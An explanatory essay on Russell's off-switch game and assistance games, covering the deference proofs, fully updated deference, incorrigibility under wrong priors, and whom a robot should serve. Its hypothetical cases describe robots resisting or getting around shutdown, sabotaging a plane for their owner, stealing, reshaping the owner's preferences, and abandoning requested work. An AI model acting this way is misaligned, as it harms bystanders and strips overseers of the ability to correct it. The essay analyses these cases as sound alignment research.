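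Russell proves in an endnote that this result does not depend on the numbers. Let *P*(*u*) be the probability density Robbie gives to the plan being worth *u* to Harriet. His expected gain from good outcomes is *G*, the integral of *u* *P*(*u*) over all positive values of *u*, and his expected loss from bad outcomes is *L*, the integral of −*u* *P*(*u*) over all negative values. Acting at once is worth *G* − *L*. If Robbie waits, Harriet stops the plan if it is bad, so the bad outcomes are worth 0 and waiting is worth *G*. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting, and the two are equal only if *L* is 0, meaning Robbie is certain the plan will not harm her. In the hotel game, *G* is 18 and *L* is 8.

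Waiting is also at least as good as dropping the plan, since *G* cannot be negative. If the booking's value ranged from −60 to +40 instead, its average would be −10, and Robbie would drop it if he could not consult Harriet. But waiting would be worth 8, because she might like the hotel.

The result comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In their version, acting at once can include disabling the off-switch, since the human has no say in either case. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision to press it is evidence about what is best for her.

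The robot would have no such reason to defer if the switch went off at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a lightning strike. If something stopped Robbie half the time, whether or not the hotel was good, waiting would be worth only 5, and he would do better to book it at once.

The proof assumes that waiting has no drawback, whereas asking questions on the coffee errand does, and that Harriet knows what is good for her. It also assumes that Robbie can learn more only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

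In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what Harriet likes would readily let her veto a hotel but would have trouble finding one worth proposing.

### When Harriet makes mistakes

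Russell says that Robbie should be less willing to defer to Harriet if she sometimes acts against her own interests. He gives no figures, but the hotel game can be used as an example. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the hotel is good or bad. She then lets a good booking go ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. Booking at once is still worth 10, so Robbie should wait only if *e* is below 8/26, or about 31 percent.

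That is a generous allowance, but it shrinks quickly as Robbie becomes more confident. When he expects a plan to do more good than harm, he should accept an error rate from Harriet of at most *L*/(*G* + *L*). If he thought the booking was worth between −10 and +90, *L* would be 0.5 and *G* would be 40.5, so he should book without waiting if Harriet was wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time.

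This explains Russell's example of a self-driving car whose passenger is a naughty two-year-old. The car should not let her switch it off in the middle of the freeway, because it has good reason to believe that driving on is safer, and her wish to stop is almost no evidence about which is better for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a similar example of a toddler riding alone to preschool. They add that the argument is about limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

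But real people's mistakes are not spread evenly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. In the hotel game, Harriet might wrongly veto a booking worth +2 but would rarely veto one worth +50. If she errs this way about 14 percent of the time overall, waiting is worth about 16.5, compared with about 14.4 if the same number of mistakes were spread evenly.

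They also derive a general formula for the case in which Robbie's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over his next best option is

*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*.

Here *S* measures how strongly Harriet's willingness to let him proceed rises with the plan's true value, and *C* is the probability that she will overrule his best guess. The first term is large when Robbie is uncertain and Harriet's choices are informative. The second is what he would expect to lose if she overruled him at random. For the car and the toddler, the first term is tiny because the car is confident and the child's choices are uninformative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sums up their finding as a need to balance the robot's uncertainty, since a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational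 human, and one too uncertain defers so readily that it is of little use.

### Forbidding the robot to disable its switch

Robbie's deference therefore depends on what he believes about the plan and about Harriet. Forbidding the machine to disable its switch would avoid that. Vardi raised this idea as a question at a 2017 conference, and Russell answers it with what he calls the loophole principle. Under this principle, people will generally be unable to write rules that keep a clever enough machine from reaching an outcome it stands to gain from, or an equivalent one.

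The hotel game shows where that incentive comes from. Suppose a machine is certain that the booking is worth +10 but thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Harriet will veto it. The machine then expects to lose 4 points by letting her decide. A rule against disabling the switch does not remove that loss, so the machine still gains if it can keep her away from the switch in a way the rule does not cover. An uncertain Robbie expects to gain 8 points by letting her decide, so he has no reason to look for a loophole.

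Russell supports the loophole principle with the example of tax law but does not prove it. The principle is most convincing for machines that are much better at finding loopholes than people are at closing them. A prohibition that did hold would have the advantage of not depending on the machine's estimate of Harriet's judgment. A car that obeyed it would let a two-year-old switch it off on the freeway, but it would also let an adult do so when it had wrongly rated that adult's judgment as unreliable.

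## Objections: whether deference lasts, and whom Robbie should serve

In the hotel game, Robbie makes a single decision while still unsure what Harriet wants. Over years of service, he would learn a great deal about her, and his reason to defer would weaken. His actions would also affect people other than Harriet. Russell raises both problems, but some critics doubt that he can solve them.

### When Robbie has finished learning

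On page 200 Russell asks whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring to Harriet, and answers "yes and yes". The first yes is harmless because, if Robbie's prior gives some probability, however small, to the preferences Harriet really has, he will become more certain and more accurate as he learns. Suppose a paperclip is worth 12 cents to her and a staple 88. Once Robbie knows this, he does exactly what she would have done in his place, so she never wants to switch him off.

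Even in this case, the human's behavior has to differ between the possibilities for the robot to tell them apart. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if it doesn't, a robot like the one with the building blocks can stay unsure, however rational the human is.

Robbie can become certain of something false about Harriet's preferences, which is dangerous. If he is certain from the start that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to her, he can never learn that the true value is 12 cents, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Instead he becomes certain that it is 25 cents, the closest value he considers possible.

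Russell explains how in a note on page 317. Robbie assumes that Harriet is slightly irrational and that the more a mistake would cost her, the less likely she is to make it. He offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. She is right to, but her refusal makes no sense at any value Robbie considers possible:

| Value of a paperclip | Four paperclips | One staple | Effect of refusing |
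|---|---|---|---|
| 12¢ (true, but ruled out) | $0.48 | $0.88 | Saves her $0.40 |
| 25¢ | $1.00 | $0.75 | Costs her $0.25 |
| 30¢ | $1.20 | $0.70 | Costs her $0.50 |
| 75¢ | $3.00 | $0.25 | Costs her $2.75 |

Robbie concludes that Harriet made a mistake, and that the mistake that costs her least is the most likely. Russell does not say how quickly the probability falls as the cost rises. If each extra 25 cents halves it, one refusal doubles the odds of 25 cents against 30 cents, and ten refusals multiply them by 1,024, so Robbie becomes surer of the wrong value each time Harriet refuses.

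In the paperclip game this error would do no harm, because making 90 staples is the best choice whether a paperclip is worth 12 cents or 25. But if Robbie traded on Harriet's behalf, he would swap one of her staples for four paperclips. He would think he had made her 25 cents, but he would have cost her 40. He would not ask first, because he would be sure of her answer. Russell also gives more serious examples. Robbie might misjudge how a very ill Harriet weighs the length of her life against its quality or, if he acts for the whole human race, how it weighs population against resources.

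Robbie could also fail to consider something Harriet cares about. Suppose she worries about the climate, and his list of her possible concerns includes sea level, temperature and rainfall but not the color of the sky. He would then turn the sky orange if doing so improved the listed items even slightly.

Russell's remedy is that Robbie should never rule out a logically possible preference. This is manageable when the preference is a single number. Robbie can start with a bell curve that covers every exchange rate, including negative ones in case Harriet would pay to be rid of her staples. But she might value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents on weekends, which no single number describes. Robbie would have to allow for any number of unknown concerns and treat a choice of hers that he cannot explain as a sign that he has missed one. Russell knew of no working version of such a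 robot, though he thought the general idea fitted current work in machine learning.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a related objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. He argues that a machine can stop deferring before it finishes learning, because a machine that can foresee finishing already has a reason to avoid being shut down.

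Scott Alexander works through the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off-switch. This is strong evidence that people don't want blue paperclips, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples.

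If the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing between them is worth 0.5 on average, and so is making half of each. If the AI lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to make what they want, though perhaps less of it. As long as they would achieve more than half of what the AI could, the AI does better by allowing itself to be switched off. With a million possibilities instead of two, guessing is worth almost nothing, so the AI should defer even to people who are very bad at getting what they want.

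Yudkowsky adds another option, which is to stay on, find out what people want and then make it. That is worth nearly 1, so it beats shutdown unless learning takes a lot of resources or people are almost as capable as the AI. This is hard to see in the hotel game because Harriet loses only one bad booking by switching Robbie off. An AI that expects to be useful for years would give up much more by shutting down.

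If the AI ended up with the right goal, people might not mind that it had stayed on. But its staying on is dangerous if every goal it considers is wrong. In Alexander's example, the AI will end up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It has good reason to ask people what that color is, but no answer will stop it from making the paperclips.

Alexander published replies from Russell, who objects that an AI could reach such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He adds that a small error might be tolerable, because if the AI's final goal gave people 99.9 percent of the benefit they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts. He also points out that staying on to observe is an action people might object to, for example if the machine were blocking a train track, so the machine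 should let them decide unless it is sure they would allow it to stay on.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. Once more evidence would not be worth the effort of gathering it, the machine has no reason to wait and can pursue the average of the goals it still considers possible. Russell grants a similar point in *If We Succeed*. But Yudkowsky also believes that, for any learning rule people now know how to write, this average would be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. He accepts that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than a full list of them, but objects that if the rule is wrong, the machine will resist attempts to correct it.

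Alexander takes the disagreement to be about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell concedes in his second yes that it could, so the remaining dispute is whether designers can write a prior broad enough to prevent it. Russell has no working example of such a prior, though Yudkowsky has not proved that one is impossible. Many researchers seem to share Yudkowsky's doubts. The post *Fully updated deference is not a strong argument…* defends the uncertainty approach but reports that almost none of the alignment researchers its author knows consider it promising, and that they most often cite this objection as the reason.

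### Assumptions behind the proof

Other critics argue that a real machine might not meet the assumptions of the off-switch game. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops the assumption that programmers have given the robot a correct prior and a correct model of rewards. CIRL is the original name for assistance games, and an incorrigible machine resists correction.

In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe plan is always worth 1. One time in ten, the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so it reads the −50 as +54. The faulty robot chooses the risky plan whatever the human says, and does not detect the error. In 5 percent of cases the human therefore loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human would do better without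 the robot.

Adding an off-switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still thinks its plan is excellent. Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code obedience to the switch. The human can now order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But this protection fails if the robot can find a way around the switch, as Russell's loophole principle would predict.

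Carey also considers a safeguard that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed. The robot follows orders for a while, then checks whether its model predicts them accurately, and defers permanently if it does not. This might catch the Robbie who keeps seeing Harriet refuse his paperclips. It would miss a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action, because that robot would predict every order perfectly and still carry out the bad action each time.

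Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. Such a module is compatible with assistance games, and Carey thinks researchers could probably describe a system like this within them. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts the finding that badly specified uncertainty can leave a machine incorrigible.

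Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Russell is one of the authors. In their example, a robot has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and stopping the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

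| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for permission, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then tell that any code the robot asks about is modern, and stops it on version 1.0, where it would crash the computer. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, the most they can get without talking.

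The robot could solve this by telling the person which kind of code it has. The person could then make every decision, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot that can pass on everything it has observed never needs to act alone. But partial improvements can make the robot defer less. They construct cases in which this happens after the person learns more, or after the robot gains a limited ability to send messages.

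The robot in this example acts in the person's interest, as the payoffs measure it. Its behavior becomes worrying if the payoffs leave out something the person cares about, because the person has fewer chances to intervene. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their model also covers only one round, assumes a rational human and includes no penalty for asking.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions two assumptions about the robot. The first is that it values learning. Russell describes his proof as a version of a well-known theorem that the expected value of information is never negative. That theorem applies to an agent that maximizes expected value, so a machine that made decisions differently might not seek Harriet's answer even if asking had no downside. The second assumption is that the robot is certain to learn what people actually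 prefer. If Robbie suspects that Harriet has misunderstood his plan, he has less reason to wait for her answer, just as he does when she is prone to mistakes. Neth argues that deference is not guaranteed, but leaves open how often it would fail.

All these results concern machines designed to play assistance games, but companies do not build today's leading models that way. They usually train a neural network by rewarding behavior that scores well, whereas Robbie would treat a score only as evidence of what Harriet wants.

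Alexander wrote in 2022 that the usual way of training neural networks had no natural place for uncertainty about human goals. Russell replied that designers could combine neural networks with more programmable methods. Laidlaw and colleagues have since built a Minecraft assistant that does this, though its task is far narrower than a chatbot's.

### What Harriet wants

So far Harriet has known her own preferences, even when Robbie did not. On pages 235 to 238 Russell considers the durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage. If Harriet has never tried it, she may not know whether she would like it. She may also wrongly expect to dislike it and avoid it for years, until somebody slips some into her fruit salad and she loves it. Robbie might know better than she does if, for example, he could detect her strong genetic tendency to hate the taste.

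Russell does not think this undermines his approach, because Robbie and Harriet can both learn about her preferences as they go. He suggests that a tactful Robbie could point out when she might be mistaken. But her uncertainty does weaken the case for deference, since Robbie has less reason to accept a veto when he is confident and she is guessing. He can suggest that she taste a fruit to find out whether she likes it, but she can't try out a career or a medical treatment so easily.

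Harriet's preferences can also change, and Robbie could make his job easier by changing them himself. Russell sees no way to forbid this outright, because any useful robot will affect what its owner wants. He suggests that machines might learn which kinds of influence people find acceptable. For instance, someone might welcome the changes that come from traveling widely, even without knowing what they will be.

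### Whom Robbie should serve

The simplest rule for a world with many people is that Robbie serves only his owner. On page 215, he reminds Harriet that her twentieth wedding anniversary dinner is that evening. She has also agreed to meet the secretary-general at seven thirty, despite Robbie's warning about the clash. Robbie tells her not to worry, because he has arranged for a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. The secretary-general sends profound apologies and will meet her for lunch the next day.

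Robbie would never have considered this if Harriet cared about the other passengers, and if she did not, he might also steal from bank accounts for her. Russell considers making owners liable for what their robots do, as most US states do with dogs that bite, but he thinks this would only teach Robbie to avoid getting caught. Even a Robbie who never broke the law would push into checkout lines and walk past a man having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting.

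Russell therefore wants Robbie to consider other people too. One possibility is to give everybody's preferences equal weight, as a utilitarian would. On page 226, Russell imagines what might happen if Robbie did this. Harriet comes home hungry after working through lunch and asks him to make dinner. He tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, that he is leaving now and that she should cook for herself. She may be proud of him, but she has spent a small fortune on a robot that won't make her dinner. Nobody would buy such a robot, so people in Somalia wouldn't get its help either.

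Russell suggests giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Society might also compensate her when it needs Robbie, and robots could coordinate so that they do not all go to Somalia at once.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in his review *Russell's Human Compatible* that giving Harriet's preferences any extra weight could bring back Robbie's incentive to cheat for her. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose delaying the plane is worth 20 to Harriet and does 60 worth of harm to everyone else. Robbie will delay it if he gives her preferences more than three times the weight of other people's. If dinner is worth 1 to Harriet and Robbie could do 100 worth of good in Somalia instead, he will stay and cook only if her preferences count more than a hundred times as much. With these numbers, any weight high enough to keep him at home would also lead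 him to delay the plane.

Coordination among robots could help. If others were already meeting most of the need in Somalia, so that Robbie would add only 2 by going, any weight between two and three would work in both cases. But he would still cheat whenever Harriet gained nearly as much as other people lost, so Hanson's objection would still apply to queue-jumping and petty theft.

Hanson is less worried about cheating than Russell is. He thinks Russell imagines a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for theft and queue-jumping and work together to discourage them. Harriet's neighbors would then have no more to fear from Robbie than from a clever human servant. Hanson's argument is plausible if the robots are about equally capable, but this policing would not protect people from the first few owners, or from anyone whose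 robot could delay a plane without the others noticing.
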